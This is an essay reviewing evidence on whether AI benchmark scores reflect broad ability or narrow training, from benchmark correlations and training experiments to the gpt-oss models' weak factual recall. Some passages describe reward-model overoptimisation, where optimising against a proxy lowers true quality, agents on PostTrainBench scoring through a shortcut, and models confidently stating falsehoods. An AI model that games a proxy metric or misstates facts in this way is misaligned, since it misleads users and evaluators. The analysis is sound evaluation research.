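Epoch AI offers two explanations for the general component. In the "deep" world, a single ability determines how well models do on seemingly unrelated tasks, and developers either raise that ability or don't. In the "contingent" world, models have many independent abilities, and developers must work on each one separately, for example by buying specialised training data. In this world, developers improve many abilities at once because customers want models that can do many things.

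A simple model shows why score data look nearly the same in both worlds. Let a model's score on benchmark *j* be

score = c + eⱼ

where *c* is the same for all of that model's scores and eⱼ is specific to the benchmark. In the deep world, *c* is the underlying ability. In the contingent world, it is the amount that the developer has spent on every benchmarked ability, which is higher for newer models and richer companies. If the variance of *c* is three times that of eⱼ, any two benchmarks have a correlation of 3/(3 + 1) = 0.75 in either world. The worlds differ in what happens to an ability that nobody tests. It still depends on *c* in the deep world, but in the contingent world nobody has paid for it.

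| | Deep world | Contingent world |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation between two benchmarks | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Share of variance in the first component of 12 benchmarks | 77% | 77% |
| Correlation between a benchmark and an untested ability | 0.75 | 0 |

Only the last row concerns unscored knowledge, and a table of benchmark scores contains no data on it. Work on a benchmark probably falls between these extremes, benefiting some untested abilities and not others, as in the two-item model of spillover.

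Epoch treats Claudiness as slight evidence for the contingent world. Anthropic concentrated on agentic coding, and its models became very good at that but not exceptional at advanced mathematics, which they should have been if one ability governed both. In Zeng and Papailiopoulos's analysis, four of the five models at one end of the second component are also versions of Claude. They cite research linking this component to how much a model has trained on the kind of task a benchmark contains. But this component is too small to show that the large one is contingent too.

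### Models of different ages and sizes

Some of the agreement between benchmarks comes from comparing old models with new ones. Suppose five yearly generations of models average 20, 35, 50, 65 and 80 points on each of two benchmarks. Within each generation, scores on each benchmark have a standard deviation of 10 points, and a model's two scores are independent. The variance between generations is 450 and the variance within them is 100, so the overall correlation is 450/550, or 0.82. Someone choosing between this year's models would find the two benchmarks unrelated.

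Epoch AI warns about this effect in its own data. The data include METR's time horizons, which cover models from GPT-2 XL in 2019 to Claude Opus 4.5 in 2025, and almost any test would rank those two models in the same order.

Researchers can subtract the trend over time from each score and measure how strongly the scores still correlate. Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, did this for 19 models and five benchmarks, and the first component's share of the variance fell from 90% to 77%. In Zhu's analysis, a similar adjustment reduced the first factor's share of the variance that the benchmarks had in common from 74.5% to 59.6%, though the uncertainty was large enough to include no fall at all. When Zhu counted each model once, instead of once for each reasoning setting, the fall was 24 percentage points. Release dates therefore explain some of the general component, but models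 of the same age that do well on one benchmark still tend to do well on others.

Model size is another common cause of scores on different benchmarks. Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, compared several ways of inferring capabilities from scores on the tasks in BIG-Bench Hard. A standard factor model produced one dominant factor that appeared to be a proxy for the number of parameters. A method based on scaling laws, which relate performance to size, ignored measurement error and overfitted the observed benchmarks. Kearns therefore combined the two in a model where size influences several capabilities, which in turn influence the scores, with some error. The combined model fitted the data better than the factor model and predicted unseen tasks more accurately than the scaling-law method. According to Zhu, removing the effect of size in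 Kearns's data reduced the mean correlation between tasks from 0.64 to 0.48.

If model size explains much of the general component, calling that component an ability is misleading. A larger model may still know more untested facts, because it has more room for obscure ones, provided that its training data contain them. Adjusting for date and size does not rule out the contingent world, because two companies may release models of the same size in the same month after spending very different amounts on specialised data.

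### What the tables leave out

All of these studies need scores from many models on the same tests, so they drop benchmarks that few people use. Zeng and Papailiopoulos started with 316 benchmarks and, after merging variants, kept 133 that had scores for at least eight models. Haznitrama and colleagues required more than 100 models per benchmark. These rules are statistically sensible, but developers have a reason to target benchmarks that everyone reports. About four-fifths of the scores in Zeng and Papailiopoulos's table came from the companies that made the models. Krakauer points out that human intelligence testing has no equivalent of a laboratory that optimises its subjects for the known tests.

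New tests give some idea of whether the correlations extend beyond the usual benchmarks. Haznitrama and colleagues adapted three neuropsychological tests for language models. Models' average scores on these tests had a correlation of 0.86 with their average scores on 11 standard benchmarks, which fits the deep reading. But the correlation was only 0.09 for one part, a set of visual puzzles in which the model must complete a pattern. The study tested only ten models, so both figures are imprecise. A measured correlation of 0.09 is compatible with a true value anywhere from about −0.6 to 0.7.

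Even a perfect correlation between benchmarks would not show how much knowledge is missing, because correlation depends only on how models score relative to one another. In the example of 10,000 topics, models could rank in the same order on the easy topics as on the harder ones, even if the best model lacked thousands of the harder ones.

Zeng and Papailiopoulos can predict a model's score in points only because other models' scores on the same benchmark show how hard it is. Nobody has that information for knowledge that has never been scored. They also point out that a predictable score does not make a benchmark unnecessary, since running it can show where a model fails. Two models that both score 90% may get different questions wrong, and neither the score nor a correct prediction of it would show which ones.

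### Predictions for stronger models

Patterns found in existing models may not hold for better ones. Researchers have studied this within single benchmarks, where they try to save money by running only a few items and estimating the full score. *How Benchmark Prediction from Fewer Data Misses the Mark* (Zhang, Dorner and Hardt, 2025) compared 11 methods for doing this on 19 benchmarks, each with complete results for at least 84 models. Each method used a new model's answers to at most 50 items.

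The simplest method estimates a model's full score by averaging its results on 50 random items. If the true score is 80%, the estimate has a standard error of about 5.7 points. Most of the other methods also use results from models that have been tested on the whole benchmark to estimate how answers to a few items relate to the full score. When a random quarter of the models were treated as new, fitting a regression to 50 random items reduced the average error by 37%.

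The researchers then fitted the methods to weaker models and used them to predict the scores of stronger ones. Most of the methods no longer beat the plain average. One exception was a method that predicts every answer and then corrects its estimate using its errors on the 50 items with known results. Its advantage was modest and shrank as the gap between the weaker and stronger models grew. *Efficient Benchmarking Is Just Feature Selection and Multiple Regression* (2026) reports the same pattern for the top 30% of models, where the plain average beat every method except this one.

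Items in one benchmark are much more alike than tested and untested knowledge are. If relationships learned from weaker models mislead even within a benchmark, it is risky to assume that a leading model's scores indicate the same breadth of knowledge as an older model's scores did.

Predictions across benchmarks seem more reliable. Zeng and Papailiopoulos predicted the scores of 27 models using only data from earlier releases and five of each new model's own scores, with a median error of 4.8 points. This figure again counts the known scores as perfect predictions, and a new release is not always stronger than the models before it. Errors of this size also matter most among the top models, whose scores are close together. In a separate test, their predictions put 92% of pairs in the right order when the true scores were at least five points apart, and 84% when closer pairs were included.

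The general component may be changing. Krakauer found that it explained 92% of the variance in scores on four benchmarks among models from March 2023 to March 2024, but 64% among models released after September 2024, when developers began to train models specifically for long reasoning. The later group contains only four models. Zhu's much larger sample from July 2026 still has a dominant first component, so there is little reason to think the component is disappearing.

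### Telling the two worlds apart

Giving every model the same preparation can make benchmarks agree more on how models rank. In *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*, Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2026) tested 61 models on 24 benchmarks, training each model on a benchmark's practice questions before testing it. They measured agreement as the share of model pairs that two benchmarks put in the same order, minus the share they put in opposite orders. On average, this rose from 0.52 to 0.76, so two benchmarks agreed on about 88% of pairs instead of 76%. For NQ-Open, which asks factual questions, average agreement with the other benchmarks rose from 0.23 to 0.74. After the training, one component accounted for 86% of the variance. *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks* (2026) describes a similar improvement for two mathematics benchmarks,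 using a method that needs no practice questions.

These results suggest that the capacity to learn is fairly general, while what a model has learned depends on what its developer prepared it for. That would make both of Epoch's readings partly right. For unscored knowledge, the lower figures from before the training are more relevant, because nobody prepares a model for a test that doesn't exist. However, the models had at most 14 billion parameters and most of the benchmarks were multiple-choice, so the figures may differ for the largest models, whose training covers much more.

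Epoch proposes finding a benchmark that measures something unusual, making sure no model has trained on it, and checking whether its scores follow the general component. It sees two obstacles. Outsiders don't know what is in most models' training data, so they can't be sure what counts as unusual. Benchmarks on which leading models do badly also attract more attention, which could make the contingent world look more plausible than it is.

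A careful version could avoid much of this. The testers would draw topics at random from a reference list before seeing any results, keep the questions private, and test models released within a few months of each other. They would publish the result whatever it was, which would deal with the attention problem, and include some models with public training data so they could check how much material on each topic it contained. Under the simple model above, the correlation between the new test and existing benchmarks would be 0.75 in the deep world and 0 in the contingent world. With 30 independently developed models, chance alone would rarely produce a correlation above 0.36. An intermediate value would indicate roughly how far the benefits of benchmark work extend. Drawing only topics with short factual answers would keep the test cheap, but it would then provide little evidence about hard-to-score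 knowledge.

Epoch AI's *9 big questions benchmarks can help answer* (2026) still leaves open which of the two readings is right, but mentions some early evidence of generalisation. Models have improved at puzzles from an undisclosed game that developers are unlikely to have trained them on specifically. They also rebuild software packages almost as well in rarely used programming languages as in common ones. Both results count against the most extreme contingent view. However, they concern skills more than facts, and reasoning well doesn't let a model recover a fact it never learned. Both tasks also have answers that a program can check, and Epoch considers it less clear how well models generalise to work that is harder to verify.

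## Experiments that optimise one score and measure something else

Published scores can't show whether the relationship between two measures is fundamental or depends on how developers chose to train their models. Experimenters can instead train a single model to raise one measure and see how another changes. Most of these experiments use small open models, and their results depend heavily on the training method.

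### A proxy that rises while the goal falls

The best-known experiment of this kind is in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, by Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton of OpenAI. Paying people to rate enough answers would have cost too much, so the researchers used a large "gold" reward model instead. They trained smaller proxy models on the gold model's labels for pairs of answers, then optimised a language model's answers against a proxy and recorded both scores. The proxy score kept rising, while the gold score rose and then fell.

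They optimised in two ways. In best-of-n sampling, the model writes *n* answers and the proxy picks one. Reinforcement learning changes the model itself. If *d* is the square root of the KL divergence, a standard measure of how far the answers have moved from the model's original ones, the gold reward R follows

best-of-n: R = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β log d)

Here α sets the early gain and β sets how quickly further optimisation erodes it. For best-of-n, the gold reward peaks at d = α/(2β), where it equals α²/(4β). Halving β therefore doubles both the best achievable reward and the distance at which it occurs. Larger proxies had a smaller β. The researchers chose the best-of-n formula using values of *n* up to 1,000, and it still held at 60,000.

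They also calculated that, under simplifying assumptions, retraining the proxy on fresh comparisons *k* times during optimisation adds βd log k to the final reward. This is an argument for renewing benchmarks regularly, although they derived the result without testing it.

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement-learning formula also fits methods that train on preferences without a separate reward model. In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) tested how the peak gold reward depends on M, the number of comparisons used to train the proxy. They used a 70-billion-parameter gold model and raised M from 600 to 300,000. The peak grew roughly with √(log M), as their theory predicted.

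The peak rises very slowly. If it were exactly proportional to √(log M), 500 times as many comparisons would have raised it by about 40%, and another 500-fold increase would add only 22%. Growth is slow because optimising against a proxy resembles picking the best of many random candidates, where each extra candidate is less likely than the last to beat the best so far. Aouad and colleagues conclude that developers should let the model move further from its starting point only in proportion to log M. For their smallest proxies, growth with log M fitted almost as well as growth with √(log M), so the exact formula is less certain than the finding that growth is slow.

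None of these studies used human judges, so they don't measure any difference between the gold model and what people want. The score they optimise is also a noisy estimate of the whole goal. A benchmark may instead measure one part of the goal accurately, and predicting what happens to the other parts requires a different experiment.

### Training on mathematics and testing everything else

Huan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, trained two copies of Qwen3-14B-Base on the same mathematics problems. One was fine-tuned to imitate correct worked solutions from a larger model. The other was trained by reinforcement learning, with a reward for reaching the right answer. They then tested both copies on mathematics, on other reasoning tasks such as code and medical questions, and on four tasks that need little reasoning, including following instructions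 and answering questions in a conversation.

| Average score (%) | Mathematics | Other reasoning | Non-reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 27.7 | 30.2 | 45.7 |
| Fine-tuning on worked solutions | 49.8 | 45.3 | 21.1 |
| Reinforcement learning | 53.8 | 51.0 | 53.2 |

(The paper prints 60.0 as the reinforcement-learning average for other reasoning, but the four scores behind it average 51.0.)

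The two trained models are only 4 points apart in mathematics but 32 points apart on the non-reasoning tasks. As in the two-item example, the scored item improved by similar amounts while the unscored ones changed in opposite directions. A third copy, trained to imitate shorter solutions, gained less than 5 points in mathematics and still lost almost 17 on the non-reasoning tasks. Huan and colleagues found that fine-tuning moved the model's outputs much further from the original than reinforcement learning did. That makes sense, since fine-tuning trains a model to write like another model, while reinforcement learning makes some of what it already writes more likely.

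It is less clear that the fine-tuned model lost knowledge. Its score on HaluEval, a test of spotting invented content, fell from 35.7% to 2.3%. HaluEval normally asks yes-or-no questions, so a score that far below guessing suggests the model stopped answering in the expected form. The original model also scored only 10% on the conversation test, so some of the improvement from reinforcement learning may come from better formatting.

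Reinforcement learning can also weaken abilities it doesn't reward. In *Beyond Reasoning Gains*, Phan, Yang and colleagues (2025) used only reasoning rewards to train a model that handles images and text, and its performance on a perception task dropped by 7%. When they mixed general data back into training and kept adjusting the weight on each objective, performance rose by 2% instead. This is a practical version of Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's proposal to hold the omitted attributes constant. This method protects abilities for which the developer has suitable data and a training signal, so it is least useful for knowledge that nobody has thought to test.

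*Where and What to Reward?* (Yin, Fu and colleagues, 2026) bears on how far the benefits of checkable training extend to work that is hard to check. It compares two reinforcement learning runs, one on 5,000 mathematics problems, where a program checked the answers, and one on 5,000 open-ended chat prompts, where a reward model scored the replies. Both runs started from Qwen3-4B-Base and used the same training algorithm. Another AI model judged the two conversation tests in the last columns.

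| Score (%) | MATH500 | HumanEval (code) | GPQA (science) | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 71.6 | 58.5 | 43.4 | 4.3 | 26.5 |
| Mathematics, checked answers | 79.8 | 82.9 | 43.4 | 29.9 | 64.2 |
| Chat, reward model | 79.2 | 82.3 | 49.0 | 61.2 | 79.4 |

Training on mathematics greatly improved performance on code and conversation, which is strong evidence that training on one skill can improve others. But it produced only 45% of the improvement that chat training did on AlpacaEval 2, and 71% on Arena-Hard. A model trained on 46 times as many checkable prompts, from many subjects, still fell short of chat training, scoring 30.3 on AlpacaEval 2 and 65.0 on Arena-Hard.

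Chat training improved the model's mathematics almost as much as mathematics training did. Both runs probably taught the model to use abilities it had already gained from pretraining, rather than teaching it a new field from 5,000 prompts.

The science scores fit that interpretation. Training on mathematics did not change the score on GPQA, a set of difficult questions in biology, physics and chemistry. The rise to 49.0 after chat training isn't good evidence of new knowledge, since two runs with smaller reward models ended at 41.9 and 42.9.

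Training on one kind of work may improve another more easily when both require similar habits. *Post-Training on Office Work Improves Software Engineering* (2026) reports that a model became better at software engineering after training on 363 office tasks, such as editing spreadsheets and managing calendars, none of which involved software engineering. Both kinds of work require a model to keep track of a long task. However, programs can check both, so the result is weak evidence about judgement or taste.

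### Recalling facts

Training can improve recall of facts that it never covered. In *Beyond Reasoning*, Yang, Zang and colleagues (2026) rewarded three models for correct answers to factual questions and had them answer without reasoning first. They removed every test question about a fact in the training set. On Natural Questions, a set of real search queries, Qwen2.5-7B still improved from 21.4% to 34.1%. Across three question sets, the average relative gain was about 27%.

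The models had mostly stored these facts already. When the researchers drew 256 answers per question from the models before training, the correct one usually appeared somewhere among them, and training made the models more likely to choose it. Training fixed about 84% of the failures where the correct answer had made up at least half of 128 samples but the model's single best guess was wrong, compared with 6–13% where the correct answer had never appeared. Scores on SimpleQA, whose questions the models could rarely answer before training, did not meaningfully improve. This kind of spillover therefore mainly repairs failed recall, so a rise in factual scores doesn't necessarily mean that the model has learned more facts.

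Rewarding a model for correct answers can also teach it falsehoods. *LLMs Memorize Their Own Hallucinations During Post-Training* (Atmakuru and Goyal, 2026) illustrates this with a model whose reasoning raises the possibility that Mount Everest is in Arizona, rejects it and then reaches a correct final answer. The reward depends only on that answer, so training strengthens the whole text, including the false statement.

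To measure the effect, they trained six open models on factual questions and collected false statements from reasoning that had led to correct answers. They turned each one into a multiple-choice question with the falsehood among the options, and calculated

m = (average rate of choosing the falsehood later in training) − (rate just before training on it)

*m* averaged 4.83 percentage points. For falsehoods the models produced on questions outside the training set, it was 0.17. Retracting a false statement made almost no difference, and the models also became less likely to decline to answer when asked about the falsehoods. Choosing a falsehood from a list is easier than stating it unprompted, so the effect on ordinary answers may be smaller. But roughly a quarter to a half of the sentences in the models' reasoning contained false statements, and a benchmark that marks only final answers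 would not detect the change.

Both studies trained on factual questions, so they don't show how training on mathematics affects factual recall. The closest evidence here is the unchanged GPQA score.

### Fewer ways to answer

A model's score normally depends on one attempt per question. Researchers can also let it try *k* times and count the question as solved if any attempt succeeds. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, the chance of solving it is

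pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

Suppose a model solves problem A on 30% of attempts and problem B on 1%. Training raises A to 60% and lowers B to 0.1%. The average single-attempt score nearly doubles, from 15.5% to about 30%. With 256 attempts, the model still solves A almost every time, but its chance of solving B at least once drops from 92% to 23%, a loss that the single-attempt average doesn't show.

In *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on mathematics problems with checked answers. Between the 5th and 20th passes through the training problems, its average single-attempt score on two other mathematics benchmarks rose from 37.3% to 37.7%, but the share of problems it could solve within 256 attempts fell from 75.2% to 70.6%. Some previously unsolved problems became solvable, but a larger number stopped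 being solvable. When the researchers trained only on problems the model had not yet solved in eight attempts, its 256-attempt score on difficult benchmarks rose above the original model's.

The net effect varies across other experiments. In *Flat-RLVR* (2026), standard reinforcement learning lost 6.3% of problems and gained 5.4%. In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026), mathematics training widened the range of problems a model could solve on one benchmark but narrowed it on AIME 2024, a competition exam, even though the model's single-attempt score on the exam improved. *Beyond Compression* (2026) found that training extended what models could solve on harder AIME problems, and the models trained by Yin and colleagues improved at every number of attempts up to 32. Training for a score can therefore narrow the range of problems a model can solve, but it doesn't always do so, and the result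 also seems to depend on how long training continues after the score has stopped rising.

Variety matters in its own right for writing. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (Karouzos, Tan and Aletras, 2026) measured how much 16 answers to the same prompt differed in meaning, for successive versions of Olmo 3. Across 15 tasks, fine-tuning on reasoning from two other models removed 62% of the original variety. Applying reinforcement learning directly to the original model removed 7%.

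The fiction results are especially relevant to hard-to-score knowledge. The original model's 16 stories were about as varied as 6.9 completely different ones. After the full training process, which included fine-tuning on examples and preferences, that number fell to about 2.6, but an AI judge preferred the new stories to the original model's more than 97% of the time. The models that went straight to reinforcement learning, which did not reward storytelling, kept nearly all of their variety. The judge preferred their stories only about half the time, so they were roughly as good as the original model's.

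Reinforcement learning doesn't always preserve variety. *I've Seen How This Goes* (2026) found that variety in the earlier OLMo-2-7B fell at every stage of training, including a final stage of reinforcement learning. That model had already been fine-tuned before this final stage, so the order of the stages may matter. *Right in the Right Way* (2026) offers a partial remedy by rewarding a model for resembling human examples as well as for passing a check. In three domains, this produced more varied outputs with the same gains in accuracy. The method requires good human examples, and in effect it adds a second measure for the quality that the first one omitted.

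### New questions for old benchmarks

A high score that came only from adapting to particular questions should fall sharply on new ones. In 2019, Benjamin Recht and colleagues tested this on ImageNet, a benchmark of labelled photographs that researchers had competed on for years, by following the original procedure to build a new test set. Models scored lower on the new set, but their ranking stayed much the same. Recht and colleagues attributed the drop to slightly harder images, not to the years of competition on the old set. Zhang and colleagues cite this work among several studies in which rankings transferred surprisingly well between older machine-learning benchmarks, even though the scores themselves often did not hold up.

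In 2024, researchers at Scale AI wrote GSM1k, a new set of grade-school mathematics problems, as a counterpart to GSM8K. Some models did noticeably worse on GSM1k, but the leading models showed little sign of having overfitted to GSM8K.

These results count against the strongest form of Goodhart's law, the claim that a measure becomes worthless once people target it. ImageNet scores were still useful for comparing models after years of competition. But a new test written to the same specification has the same gaps. In the example of 10,000 topics, new questions on the 2,000 easy topics would again give a score of about 99% and would not reveal the 3,200 harder topics the model doesn't know.

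### Training for a leaderboard

Chatbot Arena was designed to be harder to target than a fixed test. Visitors write their own prompts, compare answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) found that the prompts were still fairly predictable, with 7.3% of those from December 2024 appearing again word for word in January. Companies whose models took part in more comparisons also received more of the resulting data, and Google and OpenAI each received about a fifth of it.

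To measure how much training on Arena data helped, the researchers fine-tuned three copies of a 7-billion-parameter model on mixtures containing 0%, 30% and 70% Arena data, with the same amount of training for each. They tested the copies on ArenaHard, a set of 500 difficult prompts from the site, using GPT-4o to compare each copy's answers with those of Llama 3.1 8B.

| Share of Arena data | ArenaHard win rate | MMLU |
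|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

The win rate more than doubled while the score for general knowledge fell slightly. Singh and colleagues conclude that gains from Arena data are highly specific. The experiment supports the narrower claim that a model can do much better on the leaderboard without gaining general knowledge. The copy with the most Arena data lost only 0.6 points on MMLU, less than the copy with 30%, so MMLU scores did not fall steadily as the share of Arena data rose. MMLU is also a poor test of whether the improvement would carry over to conversations elsewhere. Several of the researchers work for Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard, though they disclose this and the experiment is simple enough for others to repeat.

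The chat training by Yin and colleagues raised a model's win rate on Arena-Hard from 26.5% to 79.4% and also improved its mathematics and code. This result is compatible with the Arena experiment, because Yin and colleagues compared a model before and after the chat training, whereas the Arena experiment compared different uses of the same training budget. Training for a leaderboard can improve a model in general and still help less with other tasks than the training it replaced.

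A company can also raise its leaderboard score without improving its model, by testing many versions privately and publishing only the best result. Singh and colleagues identified 27 private versions that Meta tested on the site before releasing Llama 4. If 27 versions were equally good and their scores differed only by chance, the best score would still be expected to be about two standard deviations above the average.

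### What pressure on a test exposes

Optimising for a benchmark can also expose easier ways to get a high score than the one its makers intended. In multiple-choice tests, for example, the writers often make up the wrong options, and the right one can stand out even to a reader who hasn't seen the question.

*What does your benchmark actually measure?*, a post by the researcher shash42, describes a way to detect when a benchmark can be answered by shortcuts. A language model converts each set of options into numbers, and a simple classifier learns to pick the right option from those numbers, without the question. Its accuracy gives a minimum estimate of how much of the benchmark can be answered by such shortcuts. The post also reports that at least half of MMMU-Pro, a test of understanding images and text together, can be answered correctly without the image.

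A benchmark's makers can use this result to repair or remove the faulty items, but it doesn't show how well any model understands images. A model that scores 80% on MMMU-Pro might use the image every time, or it might rely on shortcuts for most of its correct answers. Giving the model the same questions without the images would help to distinguish these cases, but only for the subjects in the test.

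Shortcuts can also appear in tests of agents. PostTrainBench gives an AI agent ten hours on one processor to improve a small model, and people read its scores as a sign of progress towards automated AI research. According to shash42, the two best agents at the time mostly fine-tuned the small model on reasoning from a stronger one. That works well on the benchmark, but it wouldn't work for a laboratory that already had the strongest model, because there would be no stronger one to copy.

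shash42 suggests that benchmark makers imagine training a model on similar questions until it scores 90%, and then ask what it would still be unable to do. For a small model, they could run the experiment instead of imagining it. The training would supply a model with a high score, and finding what that model lacks would still take questions from outside the benchmark.

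## Released models with high scores and missing knowledge

Unlike the small models in most controlled experiments, released models show what happens when a company has a product to promote, but outsiders have to guess how they were trained. Users have argued a great deal about gpt-oss, a pair of models that OpenAI released in August 2025.

### Strong scores and a weak one

Both gpt-oss models are open-weight, which means anyone can download and run them. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the larger one has 116.8 billion parameters and the smaller one has 20.9 billion. Each uses only a few billion of them for each word, which makes it fast and cheap to run. The smaller one runs on a machine with 16 gigabytes of memory.

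OpenAI compared the pair with o4-mini, one of its closed models. The table combines the card's headline scores with figures from a later section on hallucinations, which are false statements that a model presents as fact.

| Score (%) | gpt-oss-120b | gpt-oss-20b | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (competition mathematics, with tools) | 96.6 | 96.0 | 98.7 |
| MMLU (exam subjects) | 90.0 | 85.3 | 93.0 |
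| GPQA Diamond (PhD-level science) | 80.1 | 71.5 | 81.4 |
| HealthBench (health conversations) | 57.6 | 42.5 | 50.1 |
| SimpleQA (short factual questions), correct | 16.8 | 6.7 | 23.4 |
| SimpleQA, wrong | 78.2 | 91.4 | 75.0 |
| PersonQA (facts about people), correct | 29.8 | 15.5 | 35.6 |
| PersonQA, wrong | 49.1 | 53.2 | 36.1 |

In the first four rows, gpt-oss-120b scored close to o4-mini, and it scored higher on HealthBench. But on SimpleQA, it gave wrong answers to more than three-quarters of the questions.

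SimpleQA has 4,326 questions on subjects from science to television and video games. One question is which Dutch player scored from open play against Argentina in the 2022 men's World Cup (Wout Weghorst). According to OpenAI's *Introducing SimpleQA* (2024), hired trainers wrote questions with a single indisputable answer that would not change over time. A second trainer answered each question without seeing the first one's answer, and OpenAI kept the question only if the two agreed. After a third trainer answered a sample of 1,000, OpenAI estimated that about 3% of the questions were still faulty. A ChatGPT model marks each reply as correct, incorrect or not attempted, and a reply that names both Weghorst and a wrong player counts as incorrect.

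Most of the questions also had to be ones that GPT-4o or GPT-3.5 had answered incorrectly. The test is therefore deliberately hard, and a score of 16.8% does not mean that the model knows about a sixth of all facts. GPT-4o itself scored under 40%.

The test does show how models respond when they lack a fact. gpt-oss-120b left only 5% of the questions unanswered and o4-mini left 1.6%, so when they lacked a fact, they nearly always stated something false. In 2024, OpenAI found that its first reasoning models declined to answer more often than its other models. It suggested that reasoning might help a model recognise what it doesn't know, but these results show little sign of that benefit.

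### How far behind is it?

gpt-oss-120b is 3 points behind o4-mini on MMLU and 6.6 points behind on SimpleQA, which makes its recall of facts look like a special weakness. But a point near the top of a scale is not worth the same as a point near the bottom. Odds allow a fairer comparison. A model that answers a share *p* of the questions correctly has odds of

odds = p / (1 − p)

On MMLU, o4-mini's odds are 0.93/0.07, or 13.3, and those of gpt-oss-120b are 0.90/0.10, or 9. Dividing one by the other gives 1.5. The same calculation for the other tests gives these ratios:

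| o4-mini's odds divided by those of | GPQA Diamond | MMLU | PersonQA | SimpleQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | 1.1 | 1.5 | 1.3 | 1.5 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 1.7 | 2.3 | 3.0 | 4.3 |

By this measure, gpt-oss-120b is no further behind o4-mini on obscure facts than on exam subjects, while gpt-oss-20b is much further behind on facts. OpenAI's figures are therefore good evidence that gpt-oss-20b is especially short of factual knowledge, but weak evidence that gpt-oss-120b is. Both comparisons are with o4-mini, which gets three-quarters of SimpleQA wrong and may have the same kind of gap.

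### What users found

In *This model is unbelievably ignorant*, a discussion thread on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, the user phil111 described asking gpt-oss-20b for the six main characters of the television comedy *Two and a Half Men*, the actors who played them and the year it began. The model got the year and two characters right, gave the wrong actor for a third, and made up the other three characters and their actors. Another user in the thread could not get it to recite the Jedi and Sith codes from *Star Wars*, which total about twelve sentences. Yet phil111 reported that the model correctly answered all of the test's science and mathematics questions, including very hard ones that most models miss.

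SimpleQA would probably not reveal a gap of this kind. Most of its questions had to be ones that GPT-4o or GPT-3.5 answered incorrectly, so it has few easy questions, and GPT-4o can generally name the cast of a hit comedy. MMLU covers academic subjects. A model could therefore lose many facts that millions of people know but no exam includes, with little effect on either score.

phil111 went further and argued that gpt-oss-20b has "about an order of magnitude less broad knowledge" than two models of similar size, Gemma 3 27B and Mistral Small 24B. Their SimpleQA scores were between 10 and 12, against 6.7, which is nowhere near a factor of ten. phil111's reply to this was that nearly all of the 6.7 points came from academic questions. That may be true, but the thread has no breakdown by subject to support it.

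The evidence on the larger model is weaker. *Knowledge limitations*, another Hugging Face thread, reports that gpt-oss-120b filled out a film's cast list with famous actors who were not in the film. The poster considered the model much better than the smaller gpt-oss model but less knowledgeable than Llama 3.3 70B, which has fewer parameters. The poster accuses OpenAI of sabotage in nearly the same words as phil111, so the two threads may not be independent.

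In *OpenAI's GPT-OSS Is Already Old News*, Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi), who writes about AI and used to play the card game Magic: The Gathering professionally, collected reactions to the gpt-oss models. When asked who he was, gpt-oss-120b described a board-game reviewer with a doctorate from the University of Texas and a published game called *Möb*. Asked the same question, a 235-billion-parameter version of Qwen3, a family of Chinese open models, correctly identified his Magic career and the name of his blog but invented some of the details. The test was only one question, with one answer from each model. Qwen3 is also twice as large and uses about four times as many parameters per word, so it had more capacity to store facts about lesser-known people.

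Some bad reports may be due to the companies that host the models. Håvard Ihle, whom thezvi quotes, ran both models on a benchmark called WeirdML. gpt-oss-120b scored 35.5% when a routing service chose the host automatically and 40.2% on a host called Fireworks. The smaller model's score rose from 30.0% to 35.9% with the same change. The answer about Mowshowitz came through Fireworks, so poor hosting probably doesn't explain it. Hosting also cannot explain the SimpleQA scores, which OpenAI measured itself.

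Not all of the complaints were about facts. One user got gpt-oss-120b to put equations into poems three times, and the developer Teknium posted a screenshot of another poem with an integral in the middle. In VentureBeat's *The initial reactions to OpenAI's landmark open source gpt-oss models*, Kyle Corbitt, also a developer, similarly called the models "great at the tasks it's trained on, really bad at everything else". The HealthBench result is evidence against the claim that they are bad at everything else, as is the programmer Taelin's finding that gpt-oss-120b was smarter than Kimi K2, DeepSeek's R1 and Qwen3 on his own prompts. Both models were also among the best for their price on WeirdML, a benchmark OpenAI did not report, so their reasoning scores were not just memorised answers.

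### Small size or narrow data

OpenAI says the poor factual scores are expected because "smaller models have less world knowledge than larger frontier models". The best evidence for this is the comparison between its two models. OpenAI describes the same data for both, yet the larger model's odds of a correct answer are 2.8 times the smaller one's on SimpleQA and only 1.6 times on MMLU and GPQA Diamond. The smaller model scored slightly higher on the 2025 AIME with tools. Extra parameters seem to help most with obscure facts, as one would expect if facts take more room to store than methods of reasoning. But the larger model was also trained with almost ten times as much computation, so storage doesn't explain all of the difference.

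But size doesn't explain why phil111's science questions went so well and the television questions so badly. A small model trained on ordinary web text should lose rare facts first, whatever their subject, so it should lose the minor discoveries of minor chemists long before the cast of a comedy that millions of people watched. This argument, which phil111 makes, is the best reason in the thread to suspect the choice of data, but it depends on one person's private questions. Scores for each SimpleQA topic would test it properly.

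OpenAI disclosed very little about the training data, saying only that it contained trillions of words and word fragments, with "a focus on STEM, coding, and general knowledge". Most users who distrusted the models guessed that OpenAI had relied on synthetic data, meaning text written by other language models. Goedecke gives the fullest version of this theory in *OpenAI's new open-source model is basically Phi-5*. Phi is a series of small models that Microsoft built around synthetic text and carefully chosen textbooks. According to Goedecke, each Phi release earned impressive scores and drew enthusiasm, then disappointed people once they used it.

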